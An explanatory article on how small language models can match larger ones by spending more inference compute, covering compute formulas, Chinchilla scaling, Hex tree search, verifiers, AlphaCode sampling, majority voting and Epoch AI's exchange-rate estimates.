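# How a small AI model can match a larger one by using more compute at inference

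## What it means for a small model to match a larger one

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its developers train it once, at great expense, and people then ask it many millions of questions. This second stage is called inference. Training a larger model on more text has long been a dependable way to get better answers. Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and use more computation on each question. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, produce many answers from which a program picks one, or search through possible steps. With this extra computation, a small model sometimes scores as well as a larger one that answers directly.

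In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expect each technique to cut training compute by about a factor of ten, in return for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in inference compute. The significance of this estimate depends on what "larger" means and what baseline the increase in inference compute is measured against.

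### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them, and the count is usually written as N. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) converted a collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

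The model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token the computer multiplies nearly every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two arithmetic operations per parameter, so one token costs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP). Training costs more per token, because after each prediction the computer also has to work out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains the usual figure: this backward pass calculates one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the inputs, and so costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes 6N per token. With D for the number of training tokens:

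- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × (tokens processed)

DeepMind's Chinchilla model, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for its training. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training used as much compute as generating about four billion such answers.

Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that attention increases the compute by a fraction of roughly the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Chinchilla's width is 8,192, so attention adds only about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens. At around 100,000 tokens, it would take as much compute as everything else combined. The 2N estimate is therefore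 good for short answers but much too low for very long reasoning.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's flagship model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. N is therefore 22 billion when calculating compute, although the machine still has to hold all 235 billion in memory.

### Two meanings of "ten times larger"

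A developer with a fixed budget of training compute can spend it on a large model and little text or on a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit an equation for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

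L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, the N that gives the lowest loss grows as C to the power β/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, that power is close to one half, and the three methods gave values between 0.46 and 0.50. Model and text should therefore grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also derives from this near-equality that the best ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20, hardly changes with the budget.

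This overturned the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using a training budget ten times as large for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Chinchilla tested the new advice with the same training budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single pair of large runs. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have since also found that model size and text should grow at nearly the same rate, though one of those groups found that the best ratio falls when the text is of higher quality.

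A model with this split is compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal 1B model needs 20.2 billion tokens and 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while a 10B model needs 205.1 billion tokens and 1.23 × 10²² FLOP. Training a compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters therefore takes about ten times as much text and a hundred times as much compute. Ten times the training compute is enough for only about 3.2 times the parameters (the square root of ten).

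Developers often train the models they release on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used the same two trillion tokens for Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B. According to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, the smaller model took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train and the larger 8.1 × 10²³, so ten times the parameters required about ten times the compute. The Qwen team likewise used about 36 trillion tokens for every model in its family, including one with 0.6 billion parameters, which works out at about 60,000 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as deliberate overtraining, in which the developer uses more training compute than the performance strictly requires in order to get a small model that needs little compute to run. This has become normal practice, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*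 puts recent downloadable models at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

If a 7B model performs as well as a 70B model, it may have taken ten times or a hundred times less compute to train, depending on how much text each model was trained on.

### What counts as a match

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. The simplest measure of performance is pass@1, the probability that a single answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test.

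If the model produces k answers, one can also ask how likely it is that at least one of them is correct. This is pass@k, or coverage. For one problem it is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that any given answer is correct, and let the answers be independent of each other. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try (p = 0.05) and makes 100 tries (k = 100), the chance that every answer fails is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Coverage, the chance that at least one answer is right, is therefore about 99.4%.

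The same formula gives badly inflated results if p is a model's average score on a whole test, because the average hides how hard some problems are. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 problems, including three on which its chance of success was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 tries, the formula gives practically 100% for the two easier problems but only 39% for the hardest, an average of about 80%. Using the average of the three chances (0.36) as p would have given practically 100%. On the full test, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one answer and 70.2% with a hundred, whereas the formula applied to the average would have predicted nearly 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the result for each problem separately. They generated 200 answers per problem, counted the correct ones,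 and calculated the chance that a random draw of k answers from the 200 would include at least one correct answer.

Measuring a system by coverage assumes that someone or something can recognise the correct answer among the k. For code with a good set of tests, a computer can run the tests. Most questions have no such check, so the system has to choose which answers to submit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this with a measure called n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it generates k answers and may submit only n of them. The paper usually uses 10@k, because programming contests penalise wrong submissions. Coverage is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every answer, and it is the upper limit for any method of choosing.

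For a user who wants one answer to a question, the relevant measure is 1@k, which can be much lower than coverage. Codex-S, a version of Codex with some further training, answered 37.7% of the problems correctly with a single attempt. When it generated a hundred answers and submitted the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, it answered 44.5% correctly. Its coverage over a hundred answers was 77.5%. Codex-S might therefore match one model on 1@100 and a far stronger one on coverage. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) also points out that any model that assigns some probability to every possible text reaches 100% coverage given unlimited answers, so a coverage figure is meaningful only when k is stated.

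### Extra compared with what

Take a question to which the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply, and count 2N per token.

| | Inference compute (FLOP) | Against one answer from the 7B model | Against one answer from the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, 7B model | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1× | 0.1× |
| One answer, 70B model | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10× | 1× |
| One hundred answers, 7B model | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 100× | 10× |

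Generating a hundred answers with the small model takes a hundred times the compute of generating one, or two orders of magnitude more. If the large model uses ten times as much compute per answer, those hundred answers take only ten times the compute of one large-model answer, or one order of magnitude more. The hundredfold figure is useful to the owner of a 7B model who wants to know how much more compute each question will need, while the tenfold figure is useful to a buyer choosing between the two models. If both models are compute-optimal and the larger had ten times the training compute, it has 3.2 times the parameters, so the hundred answers take about 32 times the compute of one of its answers, or 1.5 orders of magnitude more.

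The table also leaves out the compute needed to read the question. In the formula that Brown and colleagues use, the model processes the question once, however many answers it generates. If the question and each answer are 1,000 tokens long, the model processes 2,000 tokens for one answer and 101,000 for a hundred. Generating a hundred answers then takes about fifty times as much compute as generating one, instead of a hundred times, and about five times as much as one answer from the 70B model.

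### Costs paid once and costs paid on every question

Some ways of improving a trained model need a little more training first. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates this one-time training as a share of the original training compute, and separately estimates how much more compute each answer takes. In one method, a second model called a verifier scores 100 candidate answers and the system submits the best. Training the verifier takes about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then takes 200 times as much compute as before. Asking a model to think step by step needs no extra training and makes each answer take about ten times as much compute. Fine-tuning a small model (giving it a short further round of training) on a larger model's detailed explanations takes about 2.5% of the original training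 compute and adds no compute per answer.

Whether training or inference compute matters more depends on how many questions the model will answer. Davidson and colleagues note that inference compute hardly matters to someone who only wants to show that a model can do something, but is almost all that matters to a company with a mass-market product. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines both in one budget, 6ND for training plus 2Nk for k sampled answers, and finds that small overtrained models make the best use of it.

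Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred answers from Llama 2 7B are as good as one from Llama 2 70B. Training only the small model saves about 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but each 1,000-token question then takes an extra 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the saving is gone after roughly 580 million questions. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine a service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day. At that rate, the saving would be gone in about two days.

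## First measurements, 2021 to 2022: game search, verifiers and mass sampling

The earliest of these measurements came from the board game Hex. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play it and varied how much each one searched before it moved. By the middle of 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google had found similar effects in language models that solved arithmetic problems, wrote programs and did competition mathematics. The language models had no game rules to search with, so the researchers needed another way to tell good answers from bad ones.

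### Searching for a move in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to join their own two sides of the board wins. Jones chose it because a larger board makes the game harder in a controlled way, and because the rules are simple enough that a graphics card can run about 32,000 games at once. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, which gave Jones a fixed standard to measure against.

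The networks learned by AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves only by playing against itself. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes, the network takes in the board and produces an estimate of how good the position is, together with a probability for each possible move. A program could simply play the most probable move. AlphaZero does more work and runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. The search adds one node at a time:

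1. It starts at the current position and follows the branches down. At each node it takes the move with the highest score, Q + c × P × √T / (1 + t). Here Q is the average value that the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, T is the number of times the search has passed through the node, t is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant.
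2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position as a new node.
3. It runs the network on the new position to get a value and a set of move probabilities.
4. It carries the value back up the path and updates Q for every move along the way.

The second part of the score is large for moves that have a high probability but few tries. It shrinks as t grows, so the search relies less on the network's initial probabilities and more on the positions it has examined. When the node budget runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. Jones used a modified version of this rule that works with far fewer nodes.

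The network runs once per node, so the compute per move is proportional to the number of nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refitted Jones's results for one of the networks, gives a figure of about 4.12 million FLOP per node. A search of 512 nodes therefore takes about 2.1 billion FLOP.

Jones's networks ranged from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at intervals during training and played them against each other. From the results, Jones gave each copy an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Jones set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. With the search fixed at 64 nodes, ten times as much training compute raised a player's rating by about 500 points, except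 near random or perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three.

At the suggestion of Jared Kaplan, who had led the earlier work on scaling laws for language models, Jones took networks trained with 64-node searches on the 9 × 9 board and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. More search made the same network considerably stronger, up to a plateau. Jones then worked out which combinations of training and search compute reached a given rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

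This surprised Jones, who had thought compute at test time was much cheaper than compute in training and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

Jones also describes a toy game that gives the same odds as Hex. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence. If it is not, a strong Hex player in effect tries many strategies and keeps the best.

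### How the rate changes with the level of play

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment. They fitted the ratings with an equation in which training compute C and the number of search nodes M contribute separately, each through an S-shaped curve σ:

Elo = E + σ(log C) + σ(log M)

The comparison included only networks that followed one recipe for increasing size and training together, so that the effect of search would not be confused with that of a change in recipe. The exchange rate depended on how strong the players were.

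| Level of play | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute | Increase in inference compute per tenfold saving in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.6 orders of magnitude (40×) | 1 order of magnitude (10×) | about 40× |
| Strong | 1.1 orders of magnitude (13×) | 1.6 orders of magnitude (40×) | about 5× |
| Near perfect | no exchange | no exchange | – |

Jones's figure of 15 lies between the two. Search becomes more worthwhile in strong play because a larger network alone is no longer enough. Villalobos and Atkinson found that above a rating of about −500, players needed more search nodes to improve further, whatever the size of the network. Close to perfect play, only one combination of training and search reaches the required level, so neither can be substituted for the other.

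They also combined search with the other tradeoff available in Hex, between a larger network with less training and a smaller one with more. The combined range was close to the sum of the two separate ranges. They consider this a special case and expect most pairs of techniques to gain less when combined.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero players of Connect Four and Pentago and found that DeepMind's players of Go, chess and shogi used much smaller networks than the trend in those two games would predict. If the trend holds for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same amount of training. But a smaller network lets the player search more positions in the time allowed for a move.

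Board games suit this kind of search unusually well. The program knows the rules, so it can work out which position follows from each move. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, a player never has more than 81 moves to choose from. The rules determine the winner of every finished game, and a network can play itself as often as necessary to learn which positions tend to win. AlphaZero also uses the search during training, so its networks learn from the same procedure they later use in play.

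When a language model works on a mathematics problem, by contrast, tens of thousands of tokens could come next, and there is no rule for judging how good a half-finished solution is.

### Writing out the steps

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so a model that starts with the answer has to do all the work in that one step. Writing out intermediate results gives it more steps, and it can use each result to produce the next.

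In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured how much it helps a model to write out its working. They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, now known as GSM8K, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They fine-tuned a 6B version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on the problems and their written solutions. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its working, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give just the final answer.

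Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the same kind of improvement with no further training. They put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question, and the model continued in the same style. With this chain-of-thought prompting, Google's 540B-parameter model PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with a verifier.

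Larger models can use the method too, which limits how far it helps a small one catch up. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives GSM8K scores of 33.0% for PaLM 62B and 56.5% for PaLM 540B when both write out their reasoning. A small model is most likely to match a larger one that answers without writing out its reasoning. Very small models may gain nothing, since Wei and colleagues found that the ability appears only in sufficiently large models. These experiments also did not give an exchange rate like the one for Hex. As Villalobos and Atkinson point out, a prompt either asks for reasoning or does not, so it cannot be increased gradually like the number of nodes.

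### Choosing among a hundred answers

Cobbe and colleagues wanted a way to improve models that took fewer resources than making them larger. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K, the scores rose slowly with the number of parameters. Extending the trend in a straight line, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They thought this was partly because a model has no mechanism for correcting mistakes as it writes, so one wrong step early on usually ruins the solution.

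They decided to generate many solutions and train a verifier to pick one. The training had three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, by going through the training problems twice.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one as correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. They trained the verifier on these marked solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

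For each test problem, the generator then wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one with the highest verifier score. The generator's training was short because more passes through the same problems made its solutions too similar to each other and lowered the chance that at least one of the 100 was right, even though its single best answer kept improving.

With this method, the 6B model scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned 175B model that gave one answer. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. Writing and scoring 100 solutions took about 200 times as much inference compute as a single answer from the 6B model, but only about seven times as much as one from the 175B model.

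The 175B model in this comparison had no verifier. When Cobbe and colleagues gave it one, the verifier started to help with fewer training problems than the 6B model needed. On small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit.

The 6B system improved until it had about 400 solutions to choose from and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues think that a larger collection is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions improved results further. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

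When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the two models, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Even a verifier much smaller than the generator was effective. They suspect that verifiers often relied on rough signs of quality rather than checking the mathematics closely. In one of their examples, a man divides $27,000 equally between three schools to buy books, which cost $500 per 100, so each school gets 1,800 books. The fine-tuned 6B model answered 18 because it treated $500 as the price of one book. With 100 solutions and a verifier, the system submitted the same wrong answer.

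In 2023, *TinyGSM* passed 80% with a 1.3B model. Most of the improvement came from better training data. Fine-tuning on synthetic problems written by a larger model, GPT-3.5, raised the score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it to 81.5%. The estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters was too high by a factor of several million because it was calculated as if only model size would change.

### A million programs and ten submissions

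Li and colleagues at DeepMind used the same idea on a much larger scale in AlphaCode, a system for solving problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each problem comes with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. The judges test submitted programs on further cases that contestants cannot see.

The team trained models first on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, a model wrote up to a million programs. To vary the programs, the team had the model write half in Python and half in C++, and included randomly chosen problem types and a random difficulty rating in each prompt.

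AlphaCode then reduced this collection to ten submissions in two stages. First, it ran every program on the example inputs and removed the roughly 99% that failed to give the right outputs. That could still leave thousands of programs, many of which did the same thing in different ways. AlphaCode then ran these on new inputs, written by a separate model trained for that purpose, and grouped together the programs that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, and so on.

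The new inputs were useful for grouping programs even though they came without correct outputs and some were not valid for the problem. Taking the largest groups first worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

The table below shows the share of 117 validation problems that each of three models solved with ten submissions per problem. The results are for the version that filters programs on the example tests but does not group them.

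| Programs generated per problem | 1B model | 9B model | 41B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% |

The 1B model with 10,000 sampled programs did as well as the 9B model with 1,000. The 9B model has about eight times as many parameters, so the 1B model used only about 1.3 times as much inference compute. By the 6ND formula, training the 1B model took about one-seventeenth of the compute.

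Further up the table, the 1B model needs proportionally more programs to keep up. To match the 9B model with 10,000 programs, it needs more than 100,000, and even a million are not enough to match the 9B model with 100,000. Li and colleagues found that, generally, each tenfold increase in the number of programs added a roughly constant number of percentage points, and that this gain was greater for larger models. With a large enough sampling budget, the larger models did better even at equal compute. The team ran short of compute and stopped training the 41B model early, so it would probably have done even better with full training.

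How AlphaCode chose its submissions mattered as much as the size of the model. When it picked its ten submissions at random from everything it had generated, generating more programs did not help. With a million programs, grouping raised the 1B model's score from 24.2% to 28.4%, about what the 41B model reached with 100,000 programs and no grouping. Even with grouping, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than it would have by submitting every program.

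The percentages in the table are somewhat too high. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that the 1B model had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. They found that 4% were wrong, and 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest. The Codeforces contests were a stricter test because the website's own judges ran the programs. Over ten contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%. To simulate taking part live, Li and colleagues assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would run for the whole of each contest.

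Villalobos and Atkinson later fitted curves to these results to estimate an exchange rate for sampling.

### Taking a vote

Most questions come without example tests, and training a verifier requires solutions marked as correct or incorrect. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed majority voting, which needs neither. The model answers the same question many times with chain-of-thought prompting, and a program compares only the final answers and picks the most common one.

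Lewkowycz and colleagues used majority voting with Minerva, a set of models that Google made by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They tested the models on MATH (competition problems from middle and high school), GSM8K, university science problems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Before counting votes, they used algebra software to recognise answers that are equal but look different, such as 1/√3 and √3/3.

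| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MIT courses | MMLU science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one answer | 14.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| 8B, voting | 25.4% | 28.4% | 12.5% | 43.4% |
| 62B, one answer | 27.6% | 52.4% | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| 62B, voting | 43.4% | 68.5% | 23.5% | 63.5% |
| 540B, one answer | 33.6% | 58.8% | 17.6% | 63.9% |
| 540B, voting | 50.3% | 78.5% | 30.8% | 75.0% |

The 62B model with voting clearly beat a single answer from the 540B model, which has almost nine times as many parameters, on three of the four tests. On one of these, MATH, it generated 256 answers per problem, which took about 30 times as much compute as one answer from the larger model. On the fourth test, a set of MMLU questions, it generated only 16 answers per question and came within half a percentage point of the 540B model with less than twice the compute.

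Even with voting, the 8B model never matched the accuracy of a single answer from the 62B model. It came close on MATH and the MIT problems, but on GSM8K it scored 28.4% with 100 votes, while the 62B model scored 52.4% with one answer.

The two larger models also differed in their extra mathematical training, in which the 62B model processed 109 billion tokens and the 540B model only 26 billion. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model highly undertrained compared with the others. With equal training, the 540B model would probably have been harder to beat.

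Villalobos and Atkinson plotted Minerva's scores against the number of answers sampled per problem and found that the scores levelled off. This happens under majority voting because, with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, and further samples rarely change it.

### Why the vote settles on the most common answer

A model can reach the same answer through many lines of reasoning, and the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins, whether it is right or wrong. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the chance of any other result shrinks exponentially with the number of votes.

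*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives explicit limits. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities of the wrong ones, and let k be the number of votes. If p is larger than every q, then

chance that the vote is right ≥ 1 − Σ e^(−k(√p − √qⱼ)²)

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If some wrong answer has a probability q larger than p, then

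chance that the vote is right ≤ e^(−k(√q − √p)²)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and each of forty other wrong answers 1% of the time. With 100 votes, the result is right at least 96.8% of the time, by the first formula. The model is wrong more often than it is right, but its errors are scattered, so a wrong answer rarely gets the most votes. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain the success of voting in the same way.

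With the first two numbers swapped, the correct answer has 20% and the common wrong answer 40%. By the second formula, a vote of 100 is then right at most 3.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt. Yet the correct answer is almost certainly among the hundred, because the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. Errors like the one about the price of the books are dangerous because, if most of a model's attempts contain the same mistake, the wrong number wins the vote.

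Over a whole test, the score under voting approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most probable one. The score rises quickly at first, because problems where the correct answer has a clear lead need few votes. Problems with a small lead need many more. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and its nearest rival 25%, then by the first formula it takes about 1,300 votes to reduce the risk of that rival winning to 5%. Once there are enough votes for these problems too, adding more doesn't raise the score. For example, if the correct answer is the most probable one on half of the problems, the score stays at 50% whether the model answers each problem ten thousand times or a million.

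## The 2023 rule of thumb for exchanging training compute for inference compute

Search, sampling and voting had each helped small models catch up with larger ones, but the first experiments measured compute and performance gains in different units. In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson compared the techniques on a common scale. For each one, they estimated how many orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) of inference compute replace one OOM of training compute at the same performance, and how far this exchange can go. Their rule of thumb, which summarizes these estimates, is that adding somewhat more than 1 OOM of either kind of compute saves about 1 OOM of the other. They warned that techniques and subjects differ too much for precise general figures.

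### Five techniques and their data

Villalobos and Atkinson ran their own experiments on Hex and relied on published results for everything else. Each technique they studied has one quantity that developers can adjust to shift compute between training and inference. In sampling it is the number of answers, and in tree search it is the number of nodes. Developers can also change the ratio of training text to parameters, or prune a model by removing its least important parameters and retraining the rest.

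| Technique | Data | Largest span in training compute | Largest span in inference compute | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text, fewer parameters | Chinchilla loss formula | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | none |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | span vanishes near perfect play |
| Pruning | image models | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | span grows slightly |
| Sampling, ten submissions | AlphaCode | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | none |
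| Sampling, unlimited submissions | AlphaCode | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | span grows |

The fifth technique, chain-of-thought prompting, has no figures because nobody can increase it gradually.

The techniques in the first and third rows make the opposite exchange, using more training compute to get a model that needs less compute to run. For example, pruning a network to a tenth of its size in steps of 20% takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. Neither technique can save training compute if the developer already used the least that the model's performance requires, which Villalobos and Atkinson thought was usual in 2023. A small model therefore has to use search, sampling or written reasoning to match a larger one.

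For tree search, the training compute figure comes from strong play and the inference compute figure comes from weak play, so the two don't give a one-for-one exchange rate.

### How a line of equal performance gives a rate and a span

For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a formula for performance and drew a line through all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same score. Along this line, a smaller model with less training compute makes up the difference with more inference. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) by which inference compute must rise for each OOM that training compute falls. If training compute falls by 1 OOM and inference compute rises by 1.45 OOM, the average rate is 1.45 to 1.

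The exchange rate changes along the curve. Near the lower end, the model is barely good enough, and a huge increase in inference compute saves almost no training compute. Near the upper end, a much larger model needs only slightly less inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson count only the stretch in between, where the rate is better than 6 to 1, and call it the span of efficient exchange. At the lower limit of this span, cutting training compute by another 10% takes almost twice as much inference compute (1/0.9⁶ ≈ 1.9).

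The first row of the table can be used to check this definition, because it comes from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. A model smaller than the compute-optimal one needs more training text to reach the same loss. With their exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text, a model 1.3 times smaller needs only 2% more training compute. The span begins here because the rate first comes within 6 to 1 at this point. It ends at a model 6.5 times smaller, which needs 17 times the training compute. The two points are 0.7 OOM apart in inference and 1.2 OOM apart in training, as in the table.

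With a limit of 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, the same formula gives a span of only 0.5 OOM in inference and 0.6 OOM in training. The size of a span therefore depends partly on the worst rate one will accept.

In an earlier report, Epoch AI had considered using the constant-elasticity function, a standard formula from economics, for all these exchanges, but concluded that it might not describe them well enough. Villalobos and Atkinson kept it for techniques whose span stays the same as models grow and used other curves for the rest.

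### Limited and unlimited submissions

The two sampling rows come from the same AlphaCode experiments. Villalobos and Atkinson used the scores with ten submissions to represent tasks where checking an answer takes a lot of work, and the coverage scores to represent tasks where it takes little work.

They fitted both with an S-shaped curve of the form

P = b × [r(log I − x₀) − r(log I − x₁)], where r(z) = d × log(1 + e^(z/d))

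Here P is the share of problems solved and I is the amount of inference. The function r is close to zero when z is well below zero and close to z when z is well above zero. The constant d, which can differ between the two terms, sets how gradually r bends. P therefore stays near zero until log I reaches x₀, then climbs by b for every unit of log I, and levels off at b × (x₁ − x₀) when log I reaches about x₁.

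Training compute C comes in through the steepness of the climb:

b = a × log C + A

where a and A are constants estimated from the data. More training makes the curve steeper, in line with the finding of Li and colleagues that larger models gain more from each tenfold increase in samples.

The two fits differ only in where the curve levels off. With unlimited submissions, x₁ equals x₀ + 1/b, so every model's curve eventually reaches 100%, though a smaller model's curve rises more slowly. With ten submissions, x₁ is a separate constant, so the curve levels off below 100%, and at a lower height for smaller models.

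Suppose a large model gains 10 percentage points for every order of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute and a small one gains 8, and that both start at 0% with the same amount of compute. To reach 30%, the large model needs 3 OOM and the small one 3.75. To reach 60%, they need 6 and 7.5, so the gap doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 OOM. If submissions are limited and both curves level off after 6 OOM, the small model stops at 48%, however many more samples it generates.

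Villalobos and Atkinson found that, with ten submissions, a 28-fold increase in inference compute (1.45 orders of magnitude) can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. This ratio did not seem to depend on scale, but they had little confidence in that because the data cover so few orders of magnitude.

In the AlphaCode scores, the exchange rate gets worse as the target score rises. The 9B model had 1.2 OOM more training compute than the 1B model. To match it, the 1B model needed only 0.1 OOM more inference compute when the 9B model generated 1,000 programs, but about 0.5 OOM more (by interpolation) when the 9B model generated 10,000. Both rates are better than the fitted 1.45 to 1, probably because that figure is an average over a whole span, including the part near its limit, where replacing training takes more inference compute.

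The unlimited case looks much more favourable, but its figures are less certain. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute can replace 2 OOM of training compute for low scores, and that 6 OOM can replace 4 close to perfect accuracy. Their summary table, however, lists 6 OOM replacing 3. They also say the span grows by about 0.75 OOM in each direction for every further OOM of training compute.

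These larger figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. By the 6ND formula, training compute for AlphaCode's five models ranges from about 6 × 10²⁰ to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.6 OOM, so no pair of them could show a saving of 3 or 4 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson say they extended the curve over twice the range they had fitted it to. AlphaCode also could not reach near-perfect accuracy. With a million programs per problem, the 41B model produced at least one that passed the example tests on 92.3% of problems, and many programs that pass those tests fail the hidden ones.

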